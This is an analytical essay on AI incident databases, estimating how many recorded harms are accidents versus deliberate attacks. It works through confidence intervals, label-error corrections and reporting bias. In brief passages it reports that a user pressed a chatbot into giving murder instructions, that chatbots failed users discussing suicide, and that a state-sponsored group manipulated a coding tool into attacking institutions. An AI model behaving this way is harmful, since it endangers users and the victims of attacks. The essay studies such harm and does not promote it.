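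The most likely explanation is that the developers revised the tool and ran it again. They say they have used spot-checks to correct its mistakes, so the newer labels may well be better. But if they did rerun it, part of the apparent rise from 42% to 51% comes from relabelling, and successive versions of the tracker don't form a reliable time series. Comparing years within one version avoids this problem.

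### Cars, chatbots and children

The narrower studies show how much the split depends on the kind of AI. May and colleagues sorted incidents by whether the AI misbehaved or somebody misused it:

| Kind of incident | AI misbehaved | Somebody misused it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 123 | 9 |
| Security only | 31 | 31 |
| Both | 25 | 21 |

Of the 132 safety incidents, 76 came from the automotive sector, and 50 involved Tesla's driver assistance. People seldom use a car's autopilot to hurt somebody on purpose, so a sample made up largely of car incidents will include few attacks.

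The "misuse" category also covers more than attacks. It includes a case in which a navigation algorithm forced delivery drivers onto unsafe routes, where the fault lay with how a company used the system. Half of the security incidents involved no misuse, so the number of security incidents is a poor proxy for the number of attacks. In one of the incidents without misuse, Apple's Face ID failed to tell apart two people who looked nearly identical. A single author classified the incidents, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed.

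In generative AI incidents, by contrast, malicious use was the most common of the 14 kinds of failure that Li and colleagues recorded. They counted every failure that contributed to an incident and found malicious use in 198 of 499 incidents, compared with 86 for questionable data collection and 56 for AI systems inventing false information. They contrast this with an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, who used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, which is plausible, but the two studies also used different labels and labellers. Even among the generative AI incidents, 60% involved no malicious use.

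The study of children's incidents has the lowest share of malicious use of any recent count, 17%, which is surprising because many of the incidents involved sexual harm. The coders recorded sexualisation as the main harm to the child in 316 cases and sexual exploitation in 131, a total of 447. They recorded malicious use as the cause of only 228 incidents in the whole set, so they must have assigned at least 219 of the sexual harms to some other cause.

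The explanation is probably a rule that allowed only one cause per incident. The most common cause in the data, with 398 incidents, is violation of contextual norms, which covers AI systems in settings where they don't belong. An example is Snapchat's chatbot discussing adult topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Many incidents involve both a person who abused a tool and a company that made the abuse easy. When pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nudes of their classmates in 2023, the coders chose malicious use as the cause and noted the unrestricted image tool as a contributing factor. In a similar case where the press paid more attention to the company, they could reasonably have chosen the tool as the cause and noted malicious use as the contributing factor. Gao and colleagues, who allowed several labels per incident, would have counted malicious use in both cases.

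### The rise from 2021 to 2025

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of AIID incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused mainly by a human rather than an AI. Over the same years, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew, while the share involving failures of capability or robustness shrank.

A language model assigned those labels, but human readers found a similar shift in a mostly different collection of incidents. May and colleagues counted more safety than security incidents in total from 2015 to 2022. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, they counted 26 security incidents, 19 safety incidents and 11 that were both. Generative AI accounted for much of the jump in security incidents.

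Systems that generate video, voices or images drove most of the change. They were rare in the AIID before 2022 and now account for around half of the incidents reported. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems reported most often. Booth reports that since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving all three combined.

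Fraud is the largest category of deliberate misuse. TechRound describes a British widow who lost £500,000 to someone using AI to pose as the actor Jason Momoa. A Florida woman paid $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice. Sexual images are another large category, and the offenders are sometimes children. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) mentions a teenager in Palma de Mallorca who allegedly made and shared fake nudes of classmates.

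Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, attributes 31% of deepfake incidents to fraud, 23% to explicit content and 22% to political aims. Its figures combine the AIID with data from Resemble.AI, which sells deepfake detection, so they are only a rough guide to the mix of deepfake incidents in the AIID. The MIT AI Risk Repository can't be used to check the split between fraud and explicit content, because it puts scams and sexual images in the same category. In its 1,220-incident version, that category covers 329 of the 426 incidents with malicious actors.

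Accidents did not necessarily become rarer as the share of attacks rose. Booth reports that incidents with malicious actors increased eightfold from 2022 to 2025, while the yearly total rose from roughly 100 to 362. If 57% of the 2025 incidents had malicious actors, those incidents rose from about 25 to about 205, and all others rose from around 75 to around 155. These figures are rough because they combine snapshots from different dates, but they suggest that other incidents about doubled. Some of the growth in both groups reflects closer press attention, as the AIID's editor, Daniel Atherton, told Booth.

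The total for 2025 depends on when someone counts. Cybernews worked with 346 incidents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362, up from 233 in 2024. Both numbers come from the AIID, whose editors often add an event long after it happened. Several of the 108 records that Atherton listed as new between November 2025 and January 2026 concerned earlier events, including one from 2020. Cybernews probably took its copy of the database before Stanford HAI did. The difference hardly changes the deepfake share, which would still be 49% if none of the 16 extra incidents involved a deepfake.

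The period a tally covers matters more. The National counted 190 deepfake incidents by mid-2025. They made up 17% of all incidents in the database since 2014 and almost a third of the yearly incidents since the start of 2023. Cybernews's figure of 52% covers only 2025. The three percentages are compatible if deepfakes' share kept rising, but deepfakes can look like a small part of the problem or most of it, depending on which figure is used.

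### What remains without deepfakes

Cybernews's 346 incidents include 179 deepfakes, which leaves 167 others. Deepfakes featured in 107 of the 132 frauds, so the other 25 frauds make up 15% of the remaining incidents. The share of deliberate harm among those incidents is at least 15%, because this figure excludes any hacking or propaganda that did not use a deepfake.

Combining the count with the MIT labels gives a higher estimate. If malicious actors were behind 57% of the 346 incidents, that makes about 197. Most deepfakes would be among them, but the model may have labeled some under other headings, such as toxic content. If it did so with one in five, about 54 of the 167 incidents that weren't deepfakes would be malicious, or roughly a third. The true figure depends on how the two sets of labels overlap, which neither Cybernews nor MIT reports. But unless the model put a very large number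 of deepfakes under other headings, most of the incidents that weren't deepfakes did not involve malicious actors.

Cybernews put 37 incidents from 2025 in a category for violent or unsafe content, which it considers the most severe. One is the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that the chatbot encouraged him. If it did contribute, his death was an accident in the sense that nobody was trying to cause it. In another of the 37, a man testing a chatbot called Nomi pressed it until it gave instructions for murder. He wanted a dangerous answer but did not mean to hurt anybody, so even this small category includes cases with different kinds of intent.

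Li and colleagues found a similar divide within generative AI. Malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, audio or video, but not for those that produce text. Invented information was a leading problem for text systems, for instance when lawyers filed documents citing court cases that did not exist.

Leaving deepfakes out is useful only for some purposes. A count of all AI harm has to include their victims, and a bank deciding how to protect its customers should look at the full figures, in which impersonation is prominent. But a hospital about to install diagnostic software, or a regulator of self-driving cars, learns little from the number of cloned voices. The relevant incidents for them are those involving similar systems, and for these the 2021 finding that most incidents are accidents has held up much better than it has for AI as a whole.

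## What a small number of incidents can show

Williams and Yampolskiy concluded from the 92 incidents they read that most AI incidents are accidents and that fewer than 10% result from malicious intent. Premise 2 is that there are enough incidents to support claims like these. If the 92 were a random sample, they would be more than enough to show that most incidents are accidents, but far too few to show that fewer than 10% are malicious.

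Williams and Yampolskiy read every incident then in the AI Incident Database (AIID), so "8 of 92" describes the database with no margin of error, apart from any mistakes in sorting. Chance matters only when someone uses the 92 to estimate the share in a larger group, such as all AI incidents up to then. The usual formulas for margins of error assume a random draw from that larger group. The database wasn't collected that way. It grew out of two researchers' links and some Google searches, so the margins below are best cases.

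### Eight attacks in 92 incidents

A confidence interval is a range of values for an unknown share that are compatible with the sample. If researchers drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the true share lies in one particular interval.

The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed share. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one. The method estimates it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed share and n is the number of incidents. For 8 of 92, this gives an interval of 2.9% to 14.5%. The method is unreliable for small samples and for shares near zero. If none of the 92 incidents had been attacks, the estimated standard error would have been zero and the interval 0% to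 0%, even though 92 incidents can't prove that attacks never happen.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly it does. They simulated thousands of small test results for language models, with success rates they had set themselves, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the right answer. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. One of the two methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

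$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

Here k is the number of attacks, n is the number of incidents, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula finds the lowest and highest values of the true share that are compatible with the observed share. A value is compatible if the observed share is within 1.96 times the distance that a sample of this size would typically stray from it. If the true share were 10%, samples of 92 would typically stray by 3.1 percentage points. The observed 8.7% is only 1.3 points away, so 10% is compatible. If the true share were 20%, samples would typically stray by 4.2 points, and 8.7% is 11.3 points away, so 20% is not compatible.

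With 8 attacks in 92 incidents, the Wilson interval for the share of attacks runs from 4.5% to 16.2%, far below 50%. If half of all incidents were attacks, the chance of drawing eight or fewer in a random sample of 92 would be less than one in a quadrillion. When the split is this uneven, a small sample is enough to show that attacks are the minority. Even a random sample of ten incidents with one attack would give an upper limit of about 40%.

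The sample supports the claim of "less than 10%" much less strongly. If the true share were exactly 10%, a random sample of 92 would contain eight or fewer attacks about 42% of the time, so finding eight is weak evidence that the share is lower. With an observed share of 8.7%, it would take about 2,000 incidents to bring the upper limit below 10%, which is still more than the AIID contains.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian calculation, which does give a probability for the claim itself. It starts by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the data. After 8 attacks in 92 incidents, the probability that the true share is below 10% is about 59%. If the two cases in which the AI itself was the apparent culprit aren't counted as attacks, the count falls to 6 in 92, the Wilson interval is 3.0% to 13.5%, and the probability rises to about 83%. So the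 claim is probably right about the incidents of that period, if the sample was fair, but 92 incidents aren't enough to establish it.

Chance does not explain why later tallies are higher. Gao and colleagues counted 242 malicious incidents out of 874, and the same arithmetic gives an interval of 25% to 31%, entirely above the one for 2021. The difference reflects a change in the world, in the reporting or in the readers' judgement.

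### Incidents nobody could label

In CSET's 2021 labels on the AI Incident Database, 24 of the 100 incidents are unclear and only four are deliberate or expected. Dropping the unclear incidents gives 4 of 76, or 5.3%, but this assumes they have the same mix of causes as the rest. That is doubtful because some kinds of culprit leave less evidence than others.

A safer method is to calculate the deliberate share at both extremes, which is 4% if none of the 24 was deliberate and 28% if all of them were. If the other 76 labels are correct, the true share for these 100 incidents must lie within that range. To allow for chance as well, one can take the lower Wilson limit for 4 of 100 and the upper limit for 28 of 100, which gives 1.6% to 37.5%.

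Of those 36 points, 24 come from the unclear labels, and collecting more incidents would shrink only the other 12. If annotators labelled 10,000 incidents and found the same share unclear, the bounds would still be 24 points apart. Better evidence about the existing cases would narrow that gap, but getting it usually takes a lawsuit or an official investigation.

Wide bounds can still show that most recorded incidents were accidents. At least 72 of the 100 incidents are accidents by CSET's definition, however the unclear ones are classified. (That definition counts some deliberate trickery as accidental, which is a separate problem.) Williams and Yampolskiy mention no unclear cases in their 2021 count, so they presumably counted doubtful ones as not malicious. Suppose that 22 of their 92 incidents were doubtful, about the same proportion as CSET found, and that all 22 were really attacks.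 Accidents would still be the majority, because attacks would make up 30 of the 92, or 33%, with an upper limit of 43%.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools and accounts. They coded the agent itself as having acted in 380 of the events, and found that a real party suffered harm in 33% of these. The agent's role was debatable in some records, and the share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42% depending on how those records are classified. Kumar and colleagues call these limits "identification bounds" to distinguish them from sampling intervals, because a larger catalogue would not necessarily narrow them.

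### Labels that are wrong

Other incidents have the wrong label. Two numbers describe a labeller's accuracy. Sensitivity is the fraction of attacks that the labeller marks as attacks, and specificity is the fraction of accidents marked as accidents. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains a correction from 1978 that works equally well for incidents.

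The observed share of attacks has two parts: real attacks that the labeller caught, and accidents that the labeller mistook for attacks. In symbols,

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a labeller correctly identifies 90% of attacks (its sensitivity) and 95% of accidents (its specificity). If it labels 8.7% of incidents as attacks, the true share is about 4.3%, or half that. For example, if four of the 92 incidents were attacks, the labeller would on average catch 3.6 of them and mistake 4.4 of the 88 accidents for attacks. More than half of the eight incidents labelled as attacks would then be accidents.

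The same error rates hardly change the estimate when attacks make up a large share of incidents. Correcting for them raises the intentional share in the MIT labels on the AI Incident Database from 42% to 44%. The two kinds of mistake roughly offset each other because there are fewer accidents to mistake for attacks and more attacks to miss. At these error rates, they cancel exactly when a third of incidents are attacks. The table also gives the results with the two rates swapped.

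| Observed share | Corrected, if sensitivity is 90% and specificity 95% | Corrected, if sensitivity is 95% and specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (CSET, 2021) | Below zero | Below zero |
| 8.7% (Williams and Yampolskiy) | 4.3% | Below zero |
| 28% (Gao and colleagues) | 27% | 21% |
| 42% (MIT labels, 988 incidents) | 44% | 38% |
| 51% (MIT labels, about 1,220 incidents) | 54% | 48% |

Small shares of intentional incidents are especially sensitive to labeling errors, because a few accidents mislabeled as attacks can outnumber the real attacks. Errors also matter in the bottom row, where the true share could be above or below half, depending on whether the model more often mistakes accidents for attacks or attacks for accidents.

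Edwards and colleagues explain that a share below zero, which is impossible, means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. CSET's annotators marked only 4% of incidents as deliberate, so they probably weren't mistaking 10% of accidents for deliberate harm. A rate of 5% is harder to exclude, since it could easily produce four mistakes per hundred by chance.

The error rates in the table are made up, because nobody has precisely measured the real error rates for intent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative chose the ten incidents in its pilot check to cover all seven of its risk categories, so only two came from the category for malicious actors. Two cases are too few to tell us much about how many attacks the model misses. The Initiative notes that, with ten incidents, changing one label moves a score by ten percentage points, and it plans a larger study.

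A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows why the validation study has to be large. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had compared the test with a laboratory standard, and its results implied a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is based on just 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and below zero if one more of the 32 had tested positive.

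For AI incidents, the errors may be much larger than a few percent when the categories are vague. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a ranking of security risks with a large collection of incidents involving language models. One person reviewed 1,200 incidents that several models had already sorted and overrode the models' consensus on 553 of them, or 46%. The same reviewer had disagreed with the consensus 75% of the time when working blind, so the reviewer's judgments were far from a firm standard too. Intent is probably easier to judge than the type of security weakness because there are fewer options, but it would still be a mistake to assume 95% accuracy without checking.

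### Incidents that come in groups

All of these intervals also assume the incidents are independent, meaning that one incident doesn't change the probability of another. But AI incidents often come in groups, for at least three reasons.

Criminals copy one another's methods. Impersonation scams were the largest and most repetitive group among the 108 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between November 2025 and January 2026, and Atherton (2026) describes them as "repeated variations on the same playbook". The database's roundup for the following three months describes scammers using one template in many countries, each time with a face that people there know and trust. If a gang makes twenty versions of an advertisement and the database records each as a separate incident, those twenty incidents reflect one decision to use deepfakes.

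Accidents repeat as well, because one product can fail in the same way many times. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, note that the AIID has separate entries for crashes involving the same models of vehicle, often without any technical details to tell them apart. The editors have proposed recording near-repeats as "variants" of an existing incident if they involve the same cause, the same system and similar harm. Long-running harms are also hard to count. An algorithm helped Dutch officials wrongly accuse many families of benefits fraud, and the editors could treat this as one incident or as one for each family. In CSET's set of 100 incidents, Google developed the system in 18, so a change in one company's products or in journalists' interest in it could noticeably alter the totals.

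Finally, many records may come from one publisher. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 336 events in which an agent built on generative AI acted. Of these, 81 involved realised harm (24%, Wilson interval 20% to 29%). But a single research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share with realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

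To allow for this, Kumar and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap. A computer draws sources at random from the list, with repeats allowed, takes all the records from each source it draws, and computes the share with realised harm. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the new interval. Some rounds omit the big research site and others include it two or three times, so the results vary widely and the interval grows from 20–29% to 15–38%.

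An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval two and a half times as wide corresponds to a sample about one-sixth the size. The 336 records therefore estimate this share only as precisely as about 50 independent records would. Kumar and colleagues warn that even the wider interval may be too narrow, because records from different sites can still belong to the same campaign or research programme.

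The effect can be larger still. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports on language models playing strategic games, where many trials share the same game and prompt. Resampling whole groups of trials made the intervals for individual models about four times as wide, and the interval for all the models together 7.6 times as wide. Bowyer and colleagues also tested a formula that corrects the textbook interval for groups, and found it unreliable with little data.

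Nobody has published such an analysis for the 92 incidents from 2021. If they were as strongly grouped as the registry's records, they would count as about 14 independent incidents, and the interval for the share of attacks would run from about 2% to 33%. That interval is probably too wide, since a single site is unlikely to have supplied a fifth of the incidents. Even so, all of it is below 50%, so the conclusion that most recorded incidents were accidents holds after every correction so far. The claim that attacks made up "less than 10%" was already in doubt before any correction.

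### How many incidents it takes

The recent tallies pose a harder problem, because a share near 50% leaves open which kind of incident is more common. Suppose that 55% of AI incidents are really intentional and researchers want to distinguish this from an even split. The number of independent incidents they need is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 780$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the split is even. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The 0.25 is p(1 − p) when the share p is one half, and the 0.05 is the gap between 50% and 55%. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap to 2.5 points would quadruple the number of incidents needed, to more than 3,000.

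The AIID has about 1,600 incidents. If they were independent, researchers could reliably detect a gap as small as about 3.5 percentage points. If they were as strongly grouped as the agent registry's records, they would carry only as much information as about 250 independent incidents, and the smallest detectable gap would be about nine points. Correcting for wrong labels can move the estimate from 54% to 48%, so labeling errors can affect it about as much as chance does. The current data therefore can't show whether intentional incidents make up slightly more or slightly less than half.

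Comparing two years takes even more data, because chance affects both figures. Distinguishing 50% in one year from 55% in the next would require about 1,560 independent incidents in each year. The AIID has 362 for all of 2025, and two years of that size would reliably show only differences of about ten points or more. A change of three or four points could easily be chance and doesn't need an explanation. The share of incidents with malicious actors rose by much more than ten points between 2022 and 2025, from roughly a quarter to 57%.

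### Attacks nobody has recorded yet

When a kind of attack doesn't appear in a collection of incidents, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common it could be. If none of n independent incidents is of that kind, then with 95% confidence its true share is below about 3/n. This is because, if the true share is p, the chance that a single incident is of some other kind is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

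None of the eight malicious incidents that Williams and Yampolskiy listed was a scam that used a cloned face or voice. By the rule of three, such scams made up less than about 3.3% of incidents at the time (3/92). By 2025, deepfake frauds made up 31% of the incidents that Cybernews counted. The limit may well have been correct in 2021, but the cloning tools then became cheap and convincing. Such a limit holds only while the causes of incidents stay the same.

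Even when they do stay the same, under the rule a kind of attack that has never occurred among 1,600 incidents could still account for as many as one in 530. With 362 incidents a year, that would allow about two such attacks every three years. That rate would hardly matter for most scams, but for an attack that could cause a very large loss, the lack of recorded cases offers little reassurance.

The rule also applies to tests of labelling tools. If a language model had labelled the intent of all ten pilot incidents correctly, the rule would put the upper limit on its error rate at 30%. The approximation is rough for samples below about 30, and the exact limit is 26%, which is still far too high to rule out any of the error rates in the table above. To show that a model mislabels fewer than 5% of accidents, a researcher would need the model to label about 60 accidents without a mistake.

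### Errors that remain in a large sample

A confidence interval covers only random error. Apart from the confidence level, the Wilson formula uses only the number of attacks and the number of incidents, so it does not account for how the incidents reached the database. If about half of 1,600 incidents are intentional, the interval extends roughly 2.5 percentage points either side. With 160,000 incidents, it would extend a quarter of a point. But if editors hear about scams more readily than about software errors, the narrower interval would be centred on the same wrong figure and would be less likely to contain the true share.

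*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a way to state the larger uncertainty openly. Analysts compare harm and exposure (the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred) between two periods, and attach an "uncertainty factor" to each estimate. For example, an estimate of 100 cases with a factor of three has a 95% range of about 33 to 300. A computer then draws many values from these ranges and calculates how often each conclusion follows, including the conclusion that the trend is unclear. The framework has no formula for choosing the factor, so analysts have to judge it from the quality of their evidence. Under the framework, analysts give no estimate if the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100 or if experts can't agree on a range.

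## Which incidents get recorded

At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database (AIID) between May and July 2026 involved AI-generated videos and images from Kosovo, most of them about its politicians and elections. Atherton, the database's lead editor, had seen reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. A group of robotaxi incidents added in the same period also partly reflects what the editors happened to be researching.

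One editor's curiosity can therefore change the recorded proportions of accidents and attacks. Premise 3, that the recorded incidents resemble the ones that occur, can hold even if the database is incomplete. For this comparison, it's enough that accidents and attacks have about the same chance of being recorded.

### What a count consists of

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three things that a raw count mixes together:

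recorded incidents = reporting rate × exposure × harm per unit of exposure.

The reporting rate is the fraction of incidents of a given kind that end up in the database. Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven or conversations held. Exposure multiplied by harm per unit of exposure gives the actual number of incidents. So a rising number of recorded incidents can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people use it more, or only that journalists have become more interested in it.

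Operators of self-driving vehicles in the United States must report crashes to the road safety agency NHTSA, which recorded 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4.

To make such comparisons, analysts first write a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count and over what period. For example, "Are self-driving cars getting safer?" becomes "Among self-driving vehicles, per million miles on US public roads, how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per calendar year?"

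They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. An incident database usually gives only a lower limit on the harm, because it misses most cases.

The analysts then grade the evidence. Direct measurements from an authoritative source, such as the crash filings, get the highest grade. Estimates pieced together from partial sources rank below them. The mileage for 2025 is one of these, since it combines an industry association's totals with milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo announced. Expert judgement ranks lower still, and the analysts give no estimate where even experts can't offer a usable range. The overall result gets the same confidence rating as the weaker of its two estimates.

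Finally, the analysts compare the two trends. When exposure is rising, they label the situation "escalating" if harm per use is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is falling, they label it "concentrating" if harm per use is rising and "receding" if it isn't. The table gives the results for five worked examples.

| Harm | Cases, earlier and later period | Exposure, earlier and later period | Result |
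|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving vehicles | 537, then 1,021 | 57 million miles, then 187 million | Mitigating |
| Chatbots that fail users who mention suicide or self-harm | 2.4 million conversations, then 4 million | 4 million conversations, then 12 million | Mitigating |
| Wrongful arrests after a false face match | Unknown | Rising | Unclassifiable |
| Data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks | Unknown | Unknown | Unclassifiable |
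| Deepfake investment scams | Rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

Neither example of deliberate harm can be classified. The exposure for a car crash is the distance driven, which companies track, but the exposure for a scam is the number of attempts. Scammers don't publish that number, and people don't usually report attempts that fail. Some accidents are just as hard to measure, including the wrongful arrests. The documented cases come to a handful a year. US federal agencies ran about 60,000 face searches over roughly five years, but nobody has a full count of searches by state and local police.

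The method works best for trends. If a database records one crash in 50 in each of two years, the reporting rate cancels out when an analyst divides one year's count by the other's. Comparing accidents with attacks involves two separate reporting rates, which cancel only if they are equal.

### How large the bias would have to be

The recorded ratio of accidents to attacks equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their reporting rates:

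$$\frac{\text{recorded accidents}}{\text{recorded attacks}} = \frac{\text{true accidents}}{\text{true attacks}} \times \frac{\text{reporting rate of accidents}}{\text{reporting rate of attacks}}$$

Exposure and harm per use don't appear separately because they are already part of the true numbers. If accidents and attacks were equally common, the true ratio would be 1, and the recorded ratio would equal the ratio of their reporting rates. The recorded ratio is therefore the break-even point, which is how large the reporting bias would have to be for the true numbers to be equal.

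Williams and Yampolskiy found 84 incidents without malicious intent and 8 with it, a ratio of 10.5. If accidents and attacks were really equally common, the database must have been 10.5 times as likely to record an accident as an attack. With 400 of each, for example, it would have recorded 21% of the accidents and 2% of the attacks. The required difference in recording rates is much smaller for later tallies, if everything not labelled malicious or intentional counts as an accident.

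| Tally | Accidents to attacks | Break-even ratio of reporting rates |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021 | 84 to 8 | 10.5 |
| Gao and colleagues, January 2025 | 632 to 242 | 2.6 |
| MIT labels, 988 incidents | 560 to 416 | 1.35 |
| MIT labels, incidents from 2025 only | 43% to 57% | 0.75 |

The third row counts every "intentional" incident as an attack and leaves out 12 incidents with neither label. Attacks are the majority in the last row, so the bias there would have to favor attacks instead. The true numbers would be equal if attacks were a third more likely than accidents to get into the database.

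A bias of 1.35 could easily arise without anyone noticing. According to the monitoring framework, an incident passes through six filters on its way into a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The chances of passing each filter multiply, so if accidents were 5% more likely than attacks to pass each one, they would be 1.34 times as likely to pass all six. A bias of 10.5 would require an advantage of nearly 50% at every filter.

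It would therefore take much more reporting bias to produce the early majority of accidents than any later one. Allowing for chance lowers the amount needed somewhat. At the upper end of the confidence interval for 2021, attacks made up 16.2% of incidents, and the majority would disappear if accidents were 5.2 times as likely as attacks to be recorded. The more specific claim that fewer than 10% of incidents were malicious fails if accidents were only 1.17 times as likely as attacks to be recorded.

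### Accidents that leave no record

Many automated decisions harm people who never learn that a computer made a mistake. The monitoring framework gives the hypothetical case of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone noticing the pattern.

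Real cases can take years to enter the AIID. Police in Maryland allegedly relied on a face recognition lead when they wrongly arrested a woman in June 2021, and the AIID added the incident in 2026. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Missing warnings are easy to overlook, and the AIID added this incident only in 2026 as well.

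Other unintended harms are never discrete events. Hoffmann mentions AI's energy use and the effect on education when students rely on AI too much. She also suspects that the AIID has too few cases of integration harm, such as the erratic schedules at Starbucks, compared with more spectacular cases of misuse.

Chatbot failures are so common that the AIID can hold only a tiny sample of them. In the framework's example, the harm is any conversation in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, the thoughts or behavior. A language model searched the AIID and found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated actual totals are 2.4 million conversations for 2024 and 4 million for 2025.

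Those estimates start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The analysts applied that share to all chatbots, along with the rates at which OpenAI's models gave undesired answers. The estimates are probably too high, because OpenAI measured those rates on conversations it considered challenging. But even if the figure for 2025 is a hundred times too high, there were 40,000 such conversations, compared with 12 records, a few of which describe general patterns rather than single cases.

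Invented citations in court filings allow a firmer comparison because Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, counts them separately. They are accidents as defined here, since the people who file them are careless but seldom mean any harm. Charlotin lists court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had made up. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied this, so his list leaves out fake citations that nobody caught.

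Charlotin's list contained an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it had 1,398. The software company Vaquill reports that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October, with 1,492 of them in the United States. Over this period the list grew by about 450 cases every three months.

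The AIID added at most 13 court cases from May to July 2026, or about one for every 35 that Charlotin added over a similar period. Several involve famous names, such as the law firms Sullivan & Cromwell and Boies Schiller. Most of the late April 2026 cases on Charlotin's list involve people representing themselves, and many of them got only a warning from the judge, which few newspapers would cover.

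### Attacks that leave no record

Fraud victims often don't report it. The monitoring framework cites research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. If the same rate applied to investment scams today, there would be about 20 times as many victims as complaints. The rate for investment scams may be higher, because people who have lost their savings have more reason to complain than people who have bought a useless diet pill.

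Victims who report a fraud may not know that it involved AI, for example if they never realised that a face or voice was fake. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of them mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. However, 85% of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The share of reported investment frauds that used AI could therefore be anywhere from 6% to well over half. The AIID had 21 matching incidents for 2025, although one record can cover many victims.

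Even when a scam is recorded, the tool behind it often remains unknown. Booth reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unidentified developer. Atherton told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, the press names Meta but not the software used to make them.

Companies also have reasons to keep break-ins quiet. The framework's example of large financial firms uses figures from Verizon, a telecoms company that compiles breach data from investigators, insurers and police. Nearly all the incidents it records at large firms are confirmed breaches, probably because firms handle lesser incidents themselves and call in outsiders only for serious ones. Verizon's count of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while its count for the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in who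 sent Verizon data.

None of these sources records how much AI contributed to a breach. The framework treats AI use as practically universal in sophisticated attacks on the financial sector, yet the AIID had only one matching incident in the first year and two in the second. The AIID's causal test probably explains some of this gap. Verizon assesses that attackers mainly use AI to speed up well-known techniques, so many AI-assisted breaches would probably have happened anyway and would fail the test even if the victims announced them.

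### What AI companies know

Sometimes only the company whose model an attacker used can see that AI was involved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they have caught misusing their products. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool into attacking financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies with little human help. Without that disclosure, the victims might have known about the break-ins without knowing that the attackers had used AI.

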